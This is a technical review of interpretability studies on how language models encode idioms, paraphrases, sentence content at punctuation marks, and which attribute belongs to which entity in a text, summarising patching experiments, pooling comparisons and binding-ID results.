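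Gomes then replaced individual connections inside the model with their values from the near-copies to find which ones the figurative meaning depended on. The important attention between the idiom's tokens occurred mostly in layers 0 to 2, and the figurative meaning emerged in layers 3 to 5. Nearly all of this happened at the idiom's last token, the first position that can draw on the whole phrase. This order resembles detokenization, except that the model combines whole words instead of word fragments.

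In *Tug-of-war between idioms' figurative and literal interpretations in LLMs*, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined the next words a model predicted after prompts containing one of 245 idioms. A typical prompt was "He would kick the bucket because he was so". Words such as "old" or "sick" suit the figurative reading, and "angry" or "mad" suit the literal one. For each idiom, they chose 20 words of each kind and summed the model's probabilities for each set to get a figurative score and a literal score. Most of the experiments used Llama3.2-1B, which has 16 layers.

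**Early retrieval.** To find where the figurative meaning comes from, the researchers took one attention or MLP block at a time and replaced its output at the idiom's tokens with its average output over all the idiom prompts. Only replacements in the first four layers had much effect. Replacing the attention output in layer 1 lowered the figurative score by 0.30 and raised the literal score by 0.16. The early layers therefore seem to promote the figurative reading and suppress the literal one. The same replacements had a much smaller effect on plain paraphrases such as "He would die because he was so", except at layer 0, where the MLP mattered for every kind of sentence.

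Oh and colleagues identified 20 attention heads whose removal most consistently weakened the figurative reading and strengthened the literal one. All but one were in the first five layers. They then copied the activity of these heads and of the early MLPs from an idiom into a literal paraphrase, such as "He would kick the container because he was so". On average, the figurative score rose by 0.17 and the literal score fell by 0.29, while copying activity from random components changed either score by less than 0.01. The effect varied widely between idioms, with standard deviations larger than the averages.

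Gomes also found heads that recur across idioms, including one in layer 2 that mattered for six of the eight. This head seems to respond to particular pairs of words rather than to idioms in general, much as a head in GPT-2's first layer responds to fragments that form a word or name. An attention head scores a pair of tokens by multiplying a query vector from the token that receives information by a key vector from the token that supplies it. For "bucket", the layer 2 head's score was 72 with "kicked", 50 with "hit" and 10 with "missed". For "sack", it was 81 with "hit" and 14 with "kicked".

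The small words in an idiom also matter. Changing "the" to "a" in "kicked the bucket" altered the query that later heads formed at "bucket", which changed how strongly "bucket" attended to "kicked". Gomes calls this augmented reception, meaning that early processing makes an idiom's tokens more receptive to one another in later layers.

In the prompt about the bucket, the token after the idiom is "because". Oh and colleagues found that, from about layer 4 onwards, the activation at this token resembled the figurative paraphrase more than the literal one. They then used patching to show that this activation affects the prediction. Replacing it with the activation from "He would die because" raised the figurative score by up to 0.17. Replacing it with the one from the literal paraphrase raised the literal score by up to 0.13 and lowered the figurative score by up to 0.10. Much of the information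 about the chosen reading is thus carried by a token that is outside the idiom and has little content of its own.

Information can also reach the end of the prompt directly from the idiom's tokens. To isolate this route, the researchers replaced the activations at those tokens but kept the activations at "because" from the original run. Activations from the figurative paraphrase lowered the literal score by up to 0.25, while those from the literal paraphrase lowered the figurative score by at most 0.10. The direct route therefore carries mainly the literal reading, which remains available even after the model has come to favour the figurative one at "because".

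Earlier context can change how the model interprets an idiom. In some prompts, the idiom followed a sentence that suggests literal kicking, such as "The vending machine ate his coins". Early MLPs still contributed to the figurative reading, though less than after a sentence about someone struggling to breathe. Attention in roughly layers 3 to 7 then shifted the interpretation towards the literal meaning. The model seems to retrieve the idiom's stored meaning more or less automatically and correct it afterwards if it doesn't fit the context.

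The researchers report similar patterns in three other models with up to 8 billion parameters, but every prompt followed nearly the same template, so "because" may not play the same role in other sentences. Even so, idioms show that, at least for phrases, a model can combine the meaning of the whole into a single vector while still using the ordinary meanings of the words at other positions.

### Paraphrases and translations

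Whole sentences are a harder case, since a model can't have memorised a meaning for most of them. In *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026) tested whether sentences with the same meaning have similar representations in DeepSeek-V3, a 671-billion-parameter model. They used about 2,000 English sentences of six to ten words. Each had a paraphrase with different grammar and a "syntax twin" with the same sequence of parts of speech but an unrelated meaning. For "We must carefully observe the rules", the paraphrase was "The rules must be followed with care" and the twin was "We can barely see the stars".

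For the paraphrase comparisons, they represented each sentence by the activations of its last three tokens, either averaged or joined end to end. They then compared neighbourhoods. Suppose that, among the original sentences, the closest one to sentence i is sentence j. If paraphrasing preserves the representation, the paraphrase of j should also be among the closest to the paraphrase of i. Let A be the set of originals and B the set of paraphrases, each with N sentences, and let rA(i, j) be the rank of j when the sentences in A are ordered by their distance from i. Then

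similarity = 1 − [Σ rB(i, j) + Σ rA(i, j)] / N²

The first sum covers pairs where j is i's nearest neighbour in A, and the second covers pairs where j is i's nearest neighbour in B. The result is about 0 if the two arrangements are unrelated and about 1 if every sentence has the same nearest neighbour in both. Randomly matched sentences scored about 0 at every layer.

Paraphrases had low similarity in the early layers, where different words and grammar still dominate, and high similarity in the middle ones. Their similarity did not drop clearly until the last layer. English sentences and their translations followed a similar pattern. Syntax twins, by contrast, had a similarity above 0.7 at every layer when their activations were joined end to end. Averaging the activations instead lowered the twins' similarity, because it discards token order, but made paraphrases more alike.

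The profile was not identical in every model. In Gemma3-12B, the rise in similarity between paraphrases came earlier, and a dip followed it.

Translations also gave the researchers a way to look for the shared meaning itself. For each sentence, they averaged the vectors of its translations into Arabic, Chinese, German, Italian, Spanish and Turkish. If x is the English sentence's vector and t is this average, they removed the part of x that lies along t:

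x − (x · t / |t|²) t

Removing the average representation of a sentence's non-English translations strongly reduced the similarity between its English paraphrases, mainly in the middle layers. Removing the average for an unrelated sentence had a smaller effect. Since the average includes no English text, the English sentences must share part of their representation with their translations, beyond any overlap in English vocabulary.

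A separate test measured how often a sentence's own paraphrase ranked in the top three of all the paraphrases by cosine similarity to the sentence. At the best layer, this happened 85% of the time. Removing the translation average lowered the rate to 66%, while removing an unrelated sentence's average lowered it to 83%. The correct paraphrase still ranked in the top three in most cases, so one direction per sentence accounts for only some of what a sentence and its paraphrase have in common.

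Acevedo and colleagues removed grammar in the same way, using the average vector of sentences with the same sequence of parts of speech. This reduced a classifier's accuracy at identifying that sequence from 85% to 10%. Removing the translation average instead left the accuracy at 85%, so grammar is largely separable from what the translations share. It is less clear whether removing grammar leaves what the translations share intact, because removing the grammar average lowered the neighbourhood similarity between paraphrases but raised the success rate in finding the right one from 85% to 90%. Together, the two averages accounted for at most about 40% of the squared length of a sentence's vector in the middle layers.

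### Swapping the roles

Paraphrases can have similar vectors just because they share a topic. "We must carefully observe the rules" and its paraphrase are both about rules, while most of the other sentences are about something else. The two could match, in English or across languages, even if their vectors encoded only "rules", "obey" and "careful". The rewording test should therefore also include sentences with the roles swapped.

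The main comparisons in DeepSeek-V3 do not include sentences that use the same words to make different claims. Yu and Ettinger's reversed phrases come closer, but phrases such as "law school" and "school law" make no claims, and the vectors in the older models they tested barely tracked how people judged the difference. Denning and colleagues did test full sentences, and in their models, swapping the roles in a sentence changed its vector less than putting it in the passive did.

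However, DeepSeek-V3 is more than 80 times larger than any of those models, and its paraphrases matched best in the middle layers with several tokens averaged rather than one. Both results could hold, either because larger models represent roles more strongly or because the matches in DeepSeek-V3 depend on topic. Adding role-swapped sentences to the candidates in the paraphrase search would help distinguish between these explanations.

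## Where a sentence's content is stored

Many experiments represent a sentence by the vector at its last token, which is often a full stop. This makes sense only if that vector contains the sentence's content. A full stop means very little by itself and has the same input embedding after every sentence, so any content in its later vector must come from the earlier words.

### How a full stop can carry a sentence

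Attention can bring a sentence's content to the full stop. An attention head takes a value vector from each earlier token, computed by normalizing the token's activation and multiplying it by a matrix of learned weights. After several layers, the full stop's residual stream may hold more about the sentence than about the full stop. A later token can then attend to the full stop and get the gist in one step, without collecting it from each word.

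An attention head in layer 10 that attends to a full stop can use only what the full stop's residual stream held after layer 9. If a summary of the sentence forms at the full stop in the middle layers, later tokens can read it only in higher layers.

The backward-only rule is one plausible reason why training would favour storing a sentence's content at the full stop. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) studies a mechanism by which one layer corrects another's output. It found that the mechanism was more active at numbers, dates, brackets and punctuation than at words such as "community", and it offers the backward-only rule as an explanation. Another plausible reason for favouring the full stop is that the model predicts the start of the next sentence there, and that prediction depends on more than the last word.

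### Sentiment at commas and full stops

The original evidence for summary positions comes from *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2023). The researchers studied how a model carries positive or negative sentiment from the words that express it to the position where it makes a prediction. They tested GPT-2 small on short film reviews that end with "This movie is", which the model should complete with a word such as "great" or "terrible". Some attention heads at the end of the prompt read the sentiment directly from the review's adjective and verb. Others read it from the final "movie", where earlier heads had collected it.

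Commas played a similar role in a harder task that the researchers studied in Pythia-2.8B. Each story introduces two people, one who loves parties and one who hates them. Both are then invited to a gala, and the story ends with words such as "John feels very". The researchers measured the gap between the model's scores for "excited" and "nervous". Heads near the end of the story attended mainly to the comma after the clause about John's taste in parties, and less to the words of the clause.

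To compare the commas with the words, Tigges and colleagues replaced value vectors with those from a story in which the preferences were reversed. They froze the attention weights because the model might otherwise have stopped attending to the altered commas. Replacing the values for both the words and the commas reduced the gap by 75%. Replacing only the words reduced it by 38% and replacing only the commas by 37%, so a comma contributed about as much as the clause before it.

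The researchers then put full stops after the clauses and added irrelevant text, such as a description of John's red hat. The table gives the effect of replacing the full stops divided by the effect of replacing the words before them.

| Irrelevant tokens after each clause | Full stops' effect ÷ words' effect |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 0.63 |
| 18 | 0.92 |
| 22 | 1.15 |

With 22 irrelevant tokens, the full stops mattered more than the words. The ratio does not show whether the full stops' effect grew or the words' effect shrank, and 22 tokens is a short distance. But we would expect this trend if models use nearby words directly and rely on summaries for text further back.

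The result was similar for natural text. The researchers used one-sentence film reviews that contained at least one comma and that Pythia-2.8B classified correctly. Removing the direction that separates positive from negative text, at every token and layer, lowered accuracy from 100% to 62%. Removing it only at the commas lowered accuracy to 82%, so almost half of the loss came from the commas. Removing random directions at every token changed accuracy by less than one percentage point.

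Sentiment is much simpler than a proposition, since a comma can store "negative" without storing the claim that John hates parties. The stories do require the model to use John's feeling and not the other person's. The comma might record whose feeling it is, or the later heads might find the right comma some other way. The main experiment doesn't show which is true, because freezing the attention weights fixed in advance which comma those heads read.

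### True and false statements

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, tested whether the full stop at the end of a statement carries the effect of the whole statement. They gave LLaMA-2-13B two statements labelled "TRUE" or "FALSE", followed by "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:". They then replaced activations one at a time with those from the same prompt with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago", and measured how far each replacement shifted the model from "FALSE" towards "TRUE".

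Activations had a clear effect in three places: the city's name; the end of the prompt, where the model was already forming its answer; and the statement's last word and the full stop after it, in layers up to about 15. Because the third group comes at the end of the statement, Marks and Tegmark inferred that it contains information about the full statement, and they hypothesized that this includes whether the statement is true.

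The patch cannot show what information the full stop holds, because the two prompts differ only in the city. The full stop could hold whether the statement is true, the claim that Toronto is in Canada, or just a copy of "Toronto" that later layers use to evaluate the statement. Any of these would push the answer towards "TRUE".

The effect also varied with model size. The 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter models showed it for statements about cities and for statements such as "The Spanish word 'fruta' means 'goat'." The 70-billion-parameter model showed it for cities but not for the Spanish words, so larger models don't simply make more use of full stops.

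Full stops were still convenient for the researchers' later work on truth directions. When they plotted activations from each statement's last word instead, the main differences between statements sometimes reflected that word. For example, statements ending in "China" clustered together whether or not they were true.

### Swapping and deleting punctuation

A more direct test is to move a full stop's activation into a text about something else and ask about the original claim. Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues did this in *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models* (2025) with three small models: GPT-2 small, a 1.3-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. They first trained all three further on short logic puzzles with the answers "True", "False" and "Unknown". In a typical test, they replaced the activation at the full stop after "Dave is nice" with the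 one from the full stop after "Ben is purple", then asked, "Is Ben purple?"

DeepSeek gave the answer that fitted the inserted sentence about 20% of the time at most layers but about 60% at layer 4. GPT-2's success also peaked at layer 4. The swap had almost no effect in Gemma.

Chauhan and colleagues also swapped the words of the first sentence while leaving its full stop alone. In GPT-2 and DeepSeek, the swap worked well in the earliest layers and much less well by layer 4. This suggests that the content moves from the words to the full stop at about that depth.

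This experiment comes closer than the other punctuation experiments to moving a claim from one text to another, but the models could pass it by transferring "Ben" and "purple" as loose associations. A stricter version would insert the full stop from "Ann loves Ben" and ask whether Ben loves Ann.

The same researchers tested how much the models depend on punctuation by setting activations to zero. In five of GPT-2's twelve layers, accuracy stayed high when they kept only the activations at full stops and question marks, and it collapsed when they removed only those. The same was true of one layer in DeepSeek and none in Gemma.

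Most of GPT-2's result comes from the question mark. It ends the prompt and is probably where the model produces its answer, so its importance in the last five layers is unsurprising. The full stops were necessary but not sufficient in layers 0 to 4. Zeroing can also exaggerate a token's importance, because activations are not normally zero.

Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Microscope*, measured how much of the earlier text a single token's activations contain. They trained a decoder to reconstruct everything before token i from that token's activations at all layers, and scored it by

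C(i) = −log P(w(1), …, w(i − 1) | e(i))

where the w's are the earlier tokens and e(i) is a vector made from the activations. A lower score means a better reconstruction. In the OPT, Phi and Llama models they examined, the scores were lowest at punctuation and at determiners such as "the", and much higher at nouns.

The result for determiners is harder to explain as a clause summary, because "the" comes at the start of a phrase, before most of its content. One explanation for both results is that tokens with little meaning of their own have more room to store context, wherever they occur.

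Razzhigaev and colleagues also deleted the punctuation from two tests, MMLU and BABILong. MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and BABILong scatters simple facts through up to 4,000 tokens of unrelated text. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Model | MMLU, original | MMLU, no punctuation | BABILong, original | BABILong, no punctuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 39.8 | 39.1 | 42.0 | 37.7 |
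| Mistral-7B | 42.3 | 41.1 | 37.3 | 32.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | 43.0 | 41.9 | 38.8 | 35.9 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 36.2 | 34.8 | 36.6 | 33.3 |

Deleting punctuation caused small losses on MMLU and larger ones on BABILong, where the relevant facts are further away. This fits the sentiment study's results with irrelevant text. However, deleting a full stop also removes the boundary between two sentences, which makes the text harder for anyone to read. Models that never see the punctuation may also gather content at other tokens instead. The small losses on MMLU therefore show that these models can manage without punctuation, but the models may still use it when it is there.

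### Masking everything except punctuation

A model can also be prevented from attending to most distant words while keeping access to the punctuation. Chen, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *SepLLM*, did this to Llama-3-8B-Instruct without further training. Each token could attend only to the first three tokens of the text, the 256 nearest tokens and all earlier separators (punctuation marks and line breaks).

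On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy was 77.2%, compared with 77.8% with normal attention. When the researchers also blocked the distant separators, accuracy fell to 69.7%. Widening the window to 380 nearby tokens, so that the model kept about as many tokens as it had with the separators, raised accuracy only to 70.9%. Separators also worked much better than tokens chosen at fixed intervals, so distant punctuation carries something that an arbitrary sample of distant tokens lacks.

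The mathematics result is weaker evidence about individual claims than it seems. The prompts began with eight worked examples, which probably made up most of the distant text. The question was usually close enough for the model to read word by word. The separators may therefore have carried the method or format of the examples more than any particular statement.

In a second, more informative test from the same work, the researchers hid one piece of information in a long text and asked the model to retrieve it. The model succeeded in most settings when it had access to separators, but could not do the task without them. Some specific content must therefore have reached the later tokens through the separators.

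*Punctuation-aware Hybrid Trainable Sparse Attention for Large Language Models* (2026) builds on the same idea. It describes a model that divides a long text into blocks and represents each block partly by the average of its punctuation tokens. The model uses these averages only to choose which blocks to attend to. It then attends to the individual tokens in those blocks, so the punctuation tokens don't replace the text.

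Newer and larger models do not all store information at boundaries. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) examined rhyming couplets in the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families. In one pair, the first line ended in "fright" in one version and "fear" in the other. The experiment copied activations from the "fear" version into the "fright" version and checked whether the second line rhymed with "fear".

Patching the line break had no clear effect in any of the four Llama-3 models, including the 70-billion-parameter one. It also had no effect in Gemma-3 models below 27 billion parameters. In the 27-billion-parameter Gemma, the effect reached 0.63 at layer 33, but patching the comma just before the line break did almost nothing. Patching the rhyming word itself worked in both families, and the effect peaked at 0.85 to 0.91 in the Llama models with at least 3 billion parameters.

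In this experiment, two large models handled the same text differently, and two neighbouring separators within one model behaved differently, so summary positions may not be a general property of transformers. The experiment tested rhyme, which depends on sound, so these models might still store a sentence's meaning at the line break.

### What pooling can and cannot show

A sentence's last token often provides a poor vector for comparing sentences, which suggests that it doesn't hold the sentence's full meaning. Springer and colleagues found that one random token at the end was enough to spoil the comparison. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) suggest in *LLM-based Embeddings* that the last token falls short because models learn to predict the next token, so the last activation may emphasize that token over the sentence as a whole. In their example, a sentence about a merger and another about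 an operation both lead up to the word "done". The activations just before that word could be similar although the sentences have little in common.

The table gives average scores out of 100 for several ways of turning a text into one vector. The 14 tasks include finding relevant documents, grouping texts by subject and judging whether two sentences are similar.

| Vector | LLaMA-2 7B | Qwen3 8B |
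|---|---|---|
| Last token's activation, last layer | 33.1 | 23.9 |
| Weighted average of activations, last layer | 40.5 | 28.0 |
| Average of activations, selected layers | 33.1 | 32.9 |
| Average of value vectors, selected layers | 52.3 | 51.6 |
| Value vectors weighted by the last token's attention | 32.3 | 32.9 |
| The same, with a prompt asking for the meaning in one word | 52.0 | 45.0 |

Averaged value vectors did far better than averaged activations. This cannot be because they contain extra information. A head computes a token's value vector from its normalized activation x as

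v = xW

where W is the head's matrix of learned weights. Multiplying by W can only keep, discard or rescale what is already in x. The likely explanation is that W selects what other tokens need to know about this one and leaves out much of what serves only the local prediction.

The last two rows are the most relevant to where the model itself stores the content. Weighting the value vectors by the last token's attention gives what that token takes in from the text, and this made a poor sentence vector. When Zhang and colleagues put the text in a prompt that asked for its meaning in one word, the score rose by almost 20 points for LLaMA-2 and 12 for Qwen3. Evidently the models can gather a sentence's meaning at one position when the next word depends on it, but they don't reliably do so otherwise.

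Content is also spread out in text that a model writes. Wang, Isola and Cheung (2026), in *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*, gave Qwen3-14B 1,024 image captions and asked it to imagine each scene. They took vectors from the 128 tokens it wrote in response and computed the similarity between every pair of captions:

K(i, j) = u(i) · u(j)

Here u(i) is the vector for caption i. They also computed similarities between the images, using a separate vision model, and measured how well the two sets agreed.

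The average over all 128 generated tokens scored 0.410, agreeing with the images better than any single token did. Mixing the first, middle and final thirds of the response was also better than using any one of them, so different parts contributed different information. Averaging the prompt's tokens brought no such gain. That average scored 0.184, and tokens near the end of the prompt did about as well, as expected if content gathers late in text that the model reads.

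An average of activations can represent a sentence well even if the model never uses such an average. Suppose that "Ann" is represented only at her name, "loves" only at the verb and "Ben" only at his name. The average of the three activations contains information about all three words, but only because the experimenter combined them. The best vectors in the comparison of pooling methods also average over several layers, whereas an attention head reads value vectors from one layer and combines them with its own weights. Wang and colleagues note that their averages cannot be fed back into the model to continue the text, and recommend treating them as probes rather than states the model can use.

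### A model that stores one vector per sentence

One way to find out what a single sentence vector can do is to build a model that depends on it. Borazjanizadeh and McClelland (2025), in *Modeling Language as a Sequence of Thoughts*, did this with the Thought Gestalt model, a small transformer with 12 layers. "Gestalt" here means a whole that is more than the sum of its parts. The model processes a text one sentence at a time:

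1. Each token attends to the earlier tokens of its own sentence and to a memory of up to 40 vectors, one for each preceding sentence. It cannot attend to the words of those sentences.
2. At the end of the sentence, the model takes the activation at a special end marker after layer 7 and multiplies it by a learned matrix W, which gives the sentence vector m = W h(end, 7).
3. The model adds m to the memory, where tokens in later sentences can read it.

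The model is trained only to predict the next token. When it predicts poorly in one sentence, training also adjusts the weights that produced the vectors for earlier sentences. The model therefore learns to store in those vectors whatever helps it predict later text, without anyone specifying what they should contain.

Borazjanizadeh and McClelland compared the Thought Gestalt model with a GPT-2 model of the same size, about 85 million parameters, trained on the same Wikipedia text. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options the model has for the next token, so lower is better. After training on 50 million tokens, the Thought Gestalt model reached 23.2 and GPT-2 reached 24.0. They estimated that GPT-2 would need 5–8% more data to catch up. In a separate comparison of smaller models, GPT-2 would need 33–42% more parameters.

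Sentence boundaries account for part of the gain. GPT-2's perplexity improved to 23.7 when the researchers marked the start and end of each sentence. When they made the Thought Gestalt model store one vector for every 25, 50 or 75 tokens, regardless of where sentences ended, its perplexity rose to between 24.2 and 24.7. A sentence seems to be a better unit to summarize than an arbitrary stretch of text. This agrees with the Llama-3 results, in which separators had an advantage over tokens at fixed intervals.

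The sentence vectors also need to be trained on errors in later predictions. In a test with 30 million training tokens, perplexity rose from 29.8 to 35.0 when those errors were not used to adjust earlier sentence vectors.

Ordinary transformers learn this way too, since errors in predicting later tokens also adjust how the model processes earlier ones. They could therefore learn to store useful summaries at full stops. But ordinary transformers don't need to rely on these summaries, because the original words remain available.

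Another comparison shows how much ordinary transformers use the words of earlier sentences. The researchers trained a version of GPT-2 in which each token could attend to its own sentence but only to the end markers of earlier ones. Its perplexity was 31.9, far worse than normal GPT-2's 24.0. This version builds its representations of the end markers layer by layer, as it does for all tokens, so its early layers can read only unfinished summaries. In the Thought Gestalt model, by contrast, every layer that reads the memory receives the finished vector.

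This can be reconciled with Llama-3's good results when it could see only separators among the distant tokens, because it could still see the 256 nearest tokens, which would usually include several whole sentences. Chen and colleagues also trained a 160-million-parameter model from scratch with separators and the 128 nearest tokens, and it roughly matched an ordinary model on most tests. Summaries of distant text are apparently enough for an ordinary transformer as long as it can see every recent token.

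Borazjanizadeh and McClelland also tested whether the Thought Gestalt model could reverse a relation. After "The son of Michael is John", it had to complete "The father of John is" with "Michael". Copying the final name from the first sentence would wrongly give "John". The model gave the wrong name a higher log probability than the right one, but the difference shrank steadily from about 2.5 to 1.1 as training data increased. It shrank faster than GPT-2's but had not disappeared by the end of training. Mistral 7B, an ordinary transformer trained on far more text, did not show this error, so a model does not need a dedicated sentence vector to reverse such relations correctly.

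## How models track which attribute belongs to whom

After a model reads "Greg is a nurse. Laura is a physicist.", a probe could decode "Greg", "nurse", "Laura" and "physicist" from its activations. The same four concepts would be active after "Greg is a physicist. Laura is a nurse.", which makes different claims. The concepts alone don't form a proposition because they don't specify who has which job, and a lens that translates activations into an unordered list of words could give the same list for both texts. For the first text, the model also needs to record that "nurse" goes with Greg and "physicist" with Laura.

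When a person and an attribute are paired only in the text a model is reading, the model cannot retrieve the pairing from its weights, as it can with Michael Jordan and basketball. The activations must therefore contain the pairing. Researchers have looked for such pairings by altering activations and then asking the model about the text.

### Binding IDs

In *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) proposed that a model gives a person and their attribute matching labels, called binding IDs. If the text says that Greg is a nurse and Laura is a physicist, the activations at "Greg" and "nurse" would carry ID 0, and those at "Laura" and "physicist" would carry ID 1. To answer a question about Laura's job, the model would select the attribute whose ID matches hers.

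Their hypothesis is that each ID is a pair of vectors, which the model adds to the vectors for the words. If e is an entity (here a person), a is an attribute and k is the number of the pair, the activations are

E(e, k) = f(e) + b(k)

A(a, k) = g(a) + c(k)

Here f(e) and g(a) represent the words themselves, and b(k) and c(k) are the two parts of ID k. The two parts can be different vectors, as long as the model treats them as a match.

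This form predicts that an experimenter can swap the jobs without changing any words. Let d = c(1) − c(0). Adding d at "nurse" and subtracting it at "physicist" gives

g(nurse) + c(0) + d = g(nurse) + c(1)

g(physicist) + c(1) − d = g(physicist) + c(0)

Now "nurse" matches Laura and "physicist" matches Greg. Nobody can measure c(0) or c(1) directly, but the difference between them is easy to estimate. Feng and Steinhardt averaged the activations at the second attribute over 500 texts and subtracted the average at the first attribute. The words varied from text to text, so their contributions cancelled out.

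They tested the swap on LLaMA-30B with texts in which, for example, Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand, and asked which city each person lived in. The table gives the percentage of answers that matched the original text. The scoring considered only the two places in the text, so 0% means the model always chose the other person's place.

| IDs swapped | Questions about the first person | Questions about the second person |
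|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 100 |
| Places only | 0 | 3 |
| People only | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 97 | 99 |

Swapping both sets of IDs restores the original matches, and accuracy recovered as predicted. Adding random vectors of the same length had almost no effect, so disruption alone does not explain the effect of the swaps.

The altered pairings also affected further reasoning. In a harder task, the question added facts such as "The person living in Paris likes tan" and asked which colour each person liked. LLaMA-65B answered 73–79% of these questions correctly. After either the people's or the places' IDs were swapped, only 24–28% of its answers matched the original text.

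These swaps changed activations only at the places, or at the names and the token after each name, and left those at the full stops unchanged. If the model had answered from a summary at the full stop, its answers should have stayed the same, so for these questions it evidently relied on activations at the words themselves.

### A space of labels

Binding IDs behave like points in a continuous space. In LLaMA-13B, Feng and Steinhardt first gave both entity-attribute pairs the same ID, which reduced accuracy to chance. They then gave each pair a new ID, made by mixing the differences between three existing IDs in various proportions. Accuracy stayed near 50% when the two new IDs were close together and was consistently high when they were far apart, even for mixtures well outside the range of the original three. Random directions did not work as IDs, so models seem to use a particular subspace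 for binding. Propositional probes, a later tool, use a binding subspace to decode whole claims.

Binding IDs also transfer between tasks. The researchers removed the IDs from texts about capital cities and substituted IDs from other tasks. Each text contained three pairs, so guessing would give 33% accuracy. Accuracy was 80% with IDs from texts about favourite foods and 71% with IDs from texts about coloured shapes, compared with 88% for the capital-city task's own IDs. With random IDs or none, accuracy was about 30%. Every sufficiently large model they tested in the LLaMA and Pythia families used binding IDs, and the swaps generally worked better in larger models.

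Some of this may reflect the variety of the training data. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained small networks from scratch to continue patterns such as ABA and ABB with arbitrary tokens. They then swapped the internal representations of the roles A and B. The swap changed almost none of the answers in networks trained on 200 examples, and all of them in networks trained on 100,000. A network that sees few examples can succeed by memorizing particular tokens, but this stops working as the examples become more varied.

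In a second task, matching entities with attributes, Li and Webb found that data diversity also determined whether networks developed binding IDs, and that architecture did not. Signs of binding IDs appeared even in plain MLPs, which have no attention.

Feng and Steinhardt also found a task in which a model did not use IDs. They asked Tulu-13B, a model trained to follow instructions, to classify a film review as "Positive" or "Negative", with each option labelled by a letter such as A or C. They then copied in activations from a prompt with the letters swapped, but only at the end of each option's text and the white space after it. This almost completely switched the answers. If the model had used IDs, the copy should have had no effect, because the options were in the same order in both prompts and so should have had the same IDs. The activations at the end of each option must have contained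 the letter itself. A model can therefore store both members of a pair in one place, at least when the pair is this simple.

### Recording the relation

A binding ID marks two things as a pair but does not specify how they are related. If Greg trained as a nurse and works as a teacher, the model must also record which job he trained for and which he does now. Feng and Steinhardt tested three-term sentences, such as "Carol from Italy likes arts", and the swaps worked almost perfectly. But one term was the same in both sentences of each text, so the model still had only pairs to keep apart.

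*Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (Dai, Heinzerling and Inui, 2026) studied longer texts in which each person has several attributes. In one example, Sean hails from Phoenix and resides in Perm, and Jose was born in Austin and lives in Berlin. Berlin belongs to the second person and the second relation, so its position in a grid of people and relations is (2, 2).

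The researchers trained a linear model to predict these two numbers from the activation at each attribute. In Llama3-8B-Instruct, two to five directions at layer 15 were enough to predict both almost perfectly. The attributes formed a rough grid when plotted along the two most predictive directions, with people along one axis and relations along the other.

To test whether the model uses the grid, Dai and colleagues asked questions such as "given like Sean to Perm, Jose to?", where the answer is Berlin. They shifted the activation at "Perm" in the question by one step along the relation axis. Such shifts lowered the original answer's score and raised the score of the attribute one step along. Disturbing activations along the grid's directions reduced accuracy, while disturbing them along random directions had little effect.

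The grid reflects meaning as well as order. Attributes that followed similar relations, such as "works as" and "serves as", lay close together, and those that followed "hates being" lay further away. The grid's layout is similar across subjects, but its location in activation space varies, so directions fitted to texts about one subject did not always work for another until the researchers corrected for the shift between the two sets of activations.

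### How a question finds its answer

Labels are useful only if the model can match them when a question arrives. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) describes a lookback mechanism that does this matching. The mechanism uses two copies of the same label, called the address and the pointer, and a payload, which is the information the model needs.

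Suppose Laura, a physicist, is the second person in a text, and the question is "What is Laura's job?" Her label is "second". One copy of the label is stored at "physicist", along with the word's meaning. This copy serves as the address, and the meaning is the payload. The other copy reaches the end of the question and serves as the pointer. An attention head there computes its query from the pointer. The query matches the key at "physicist", so the head copies the payload to the end of the question. The model can thus prepare for many possible questions before one is asked.

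Prakash and colleagues tested this with stories in which two characters each fill a container with a drink. They asked what one character believes a container holds. The model uses two lookbacks: the first matches both the character and the container, and the second retrieves the drink. In Llama-3-70B-Instruct, the process was as follows:

1. In layers 20–34, the activations at the characters and containers record whether each came first or second.
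2. By layers 33–38, the activation at each drink contains the labels of its character and container, as well as a label for the drink itself.
3. At the end of the question, the model matches the character and container and retrieves the drink's label, which is present there in layers 34–52.
4. Between layers 52 and 56, the model uses that label to find the drink and retrieve the word.

The most persuasive evidence comes from a patch that produced an answer correct in neither story. In the original story the drinks were beer and then coffee, and the right answer was coffee. A second story had different drinks and reversed the order of the characters and containers, so that the right answer was tea, the first drink. When the researchers copied the activation at the end of the second prompt into the first in layers 34–52, the model answered "beer", so the copied activation must have represented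 "the first drink". After layer 56, the same patch produced "tea", because the activation now contained the word.

### Three ways to find the answer

"First" and "second" are easy to tell apart in a list of two or three pairs, but positions in longer lists are harder, as the confusion between neighbouring binding IDs suggests. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) found in *Mixing Mechanisms* that models combine three kinds of pointer. Suppose the text says "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, and Tim loves tea" and the question is "What does Tim love?"

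- The **positional** mechanism looks for the fourth clause, because Tim is in the fourth clause.
- The **lexical** mechanism looks for the clause that contains "Tim".
- The **reflexive** mechanism looks for "tea" itself, using a pointer that originally came from that word.

All three mechanisms normally lead to "tea". To separate them, the researchers used a second text, "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, and Tim loves tea", with the question "What does Ann love?" They copied the activation at the end of this question into the run on the first text, where each mechanism would now lead to a different answer.

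| Mechanism | What the copied activation points to | Answer in the first text |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | The second clause | jam |
| Lexical | The clause about Ann | ale |
| Reflexive | The word "pie" | pie |

In Gemma-2-2B, the activation at the end of the question contained the relevant information in layers 16–18 and the answer itself in later layers. At the entities' tokens, positional and lexical information mattered in layers 12–19, and reflexive information mattered in layers 6–12.

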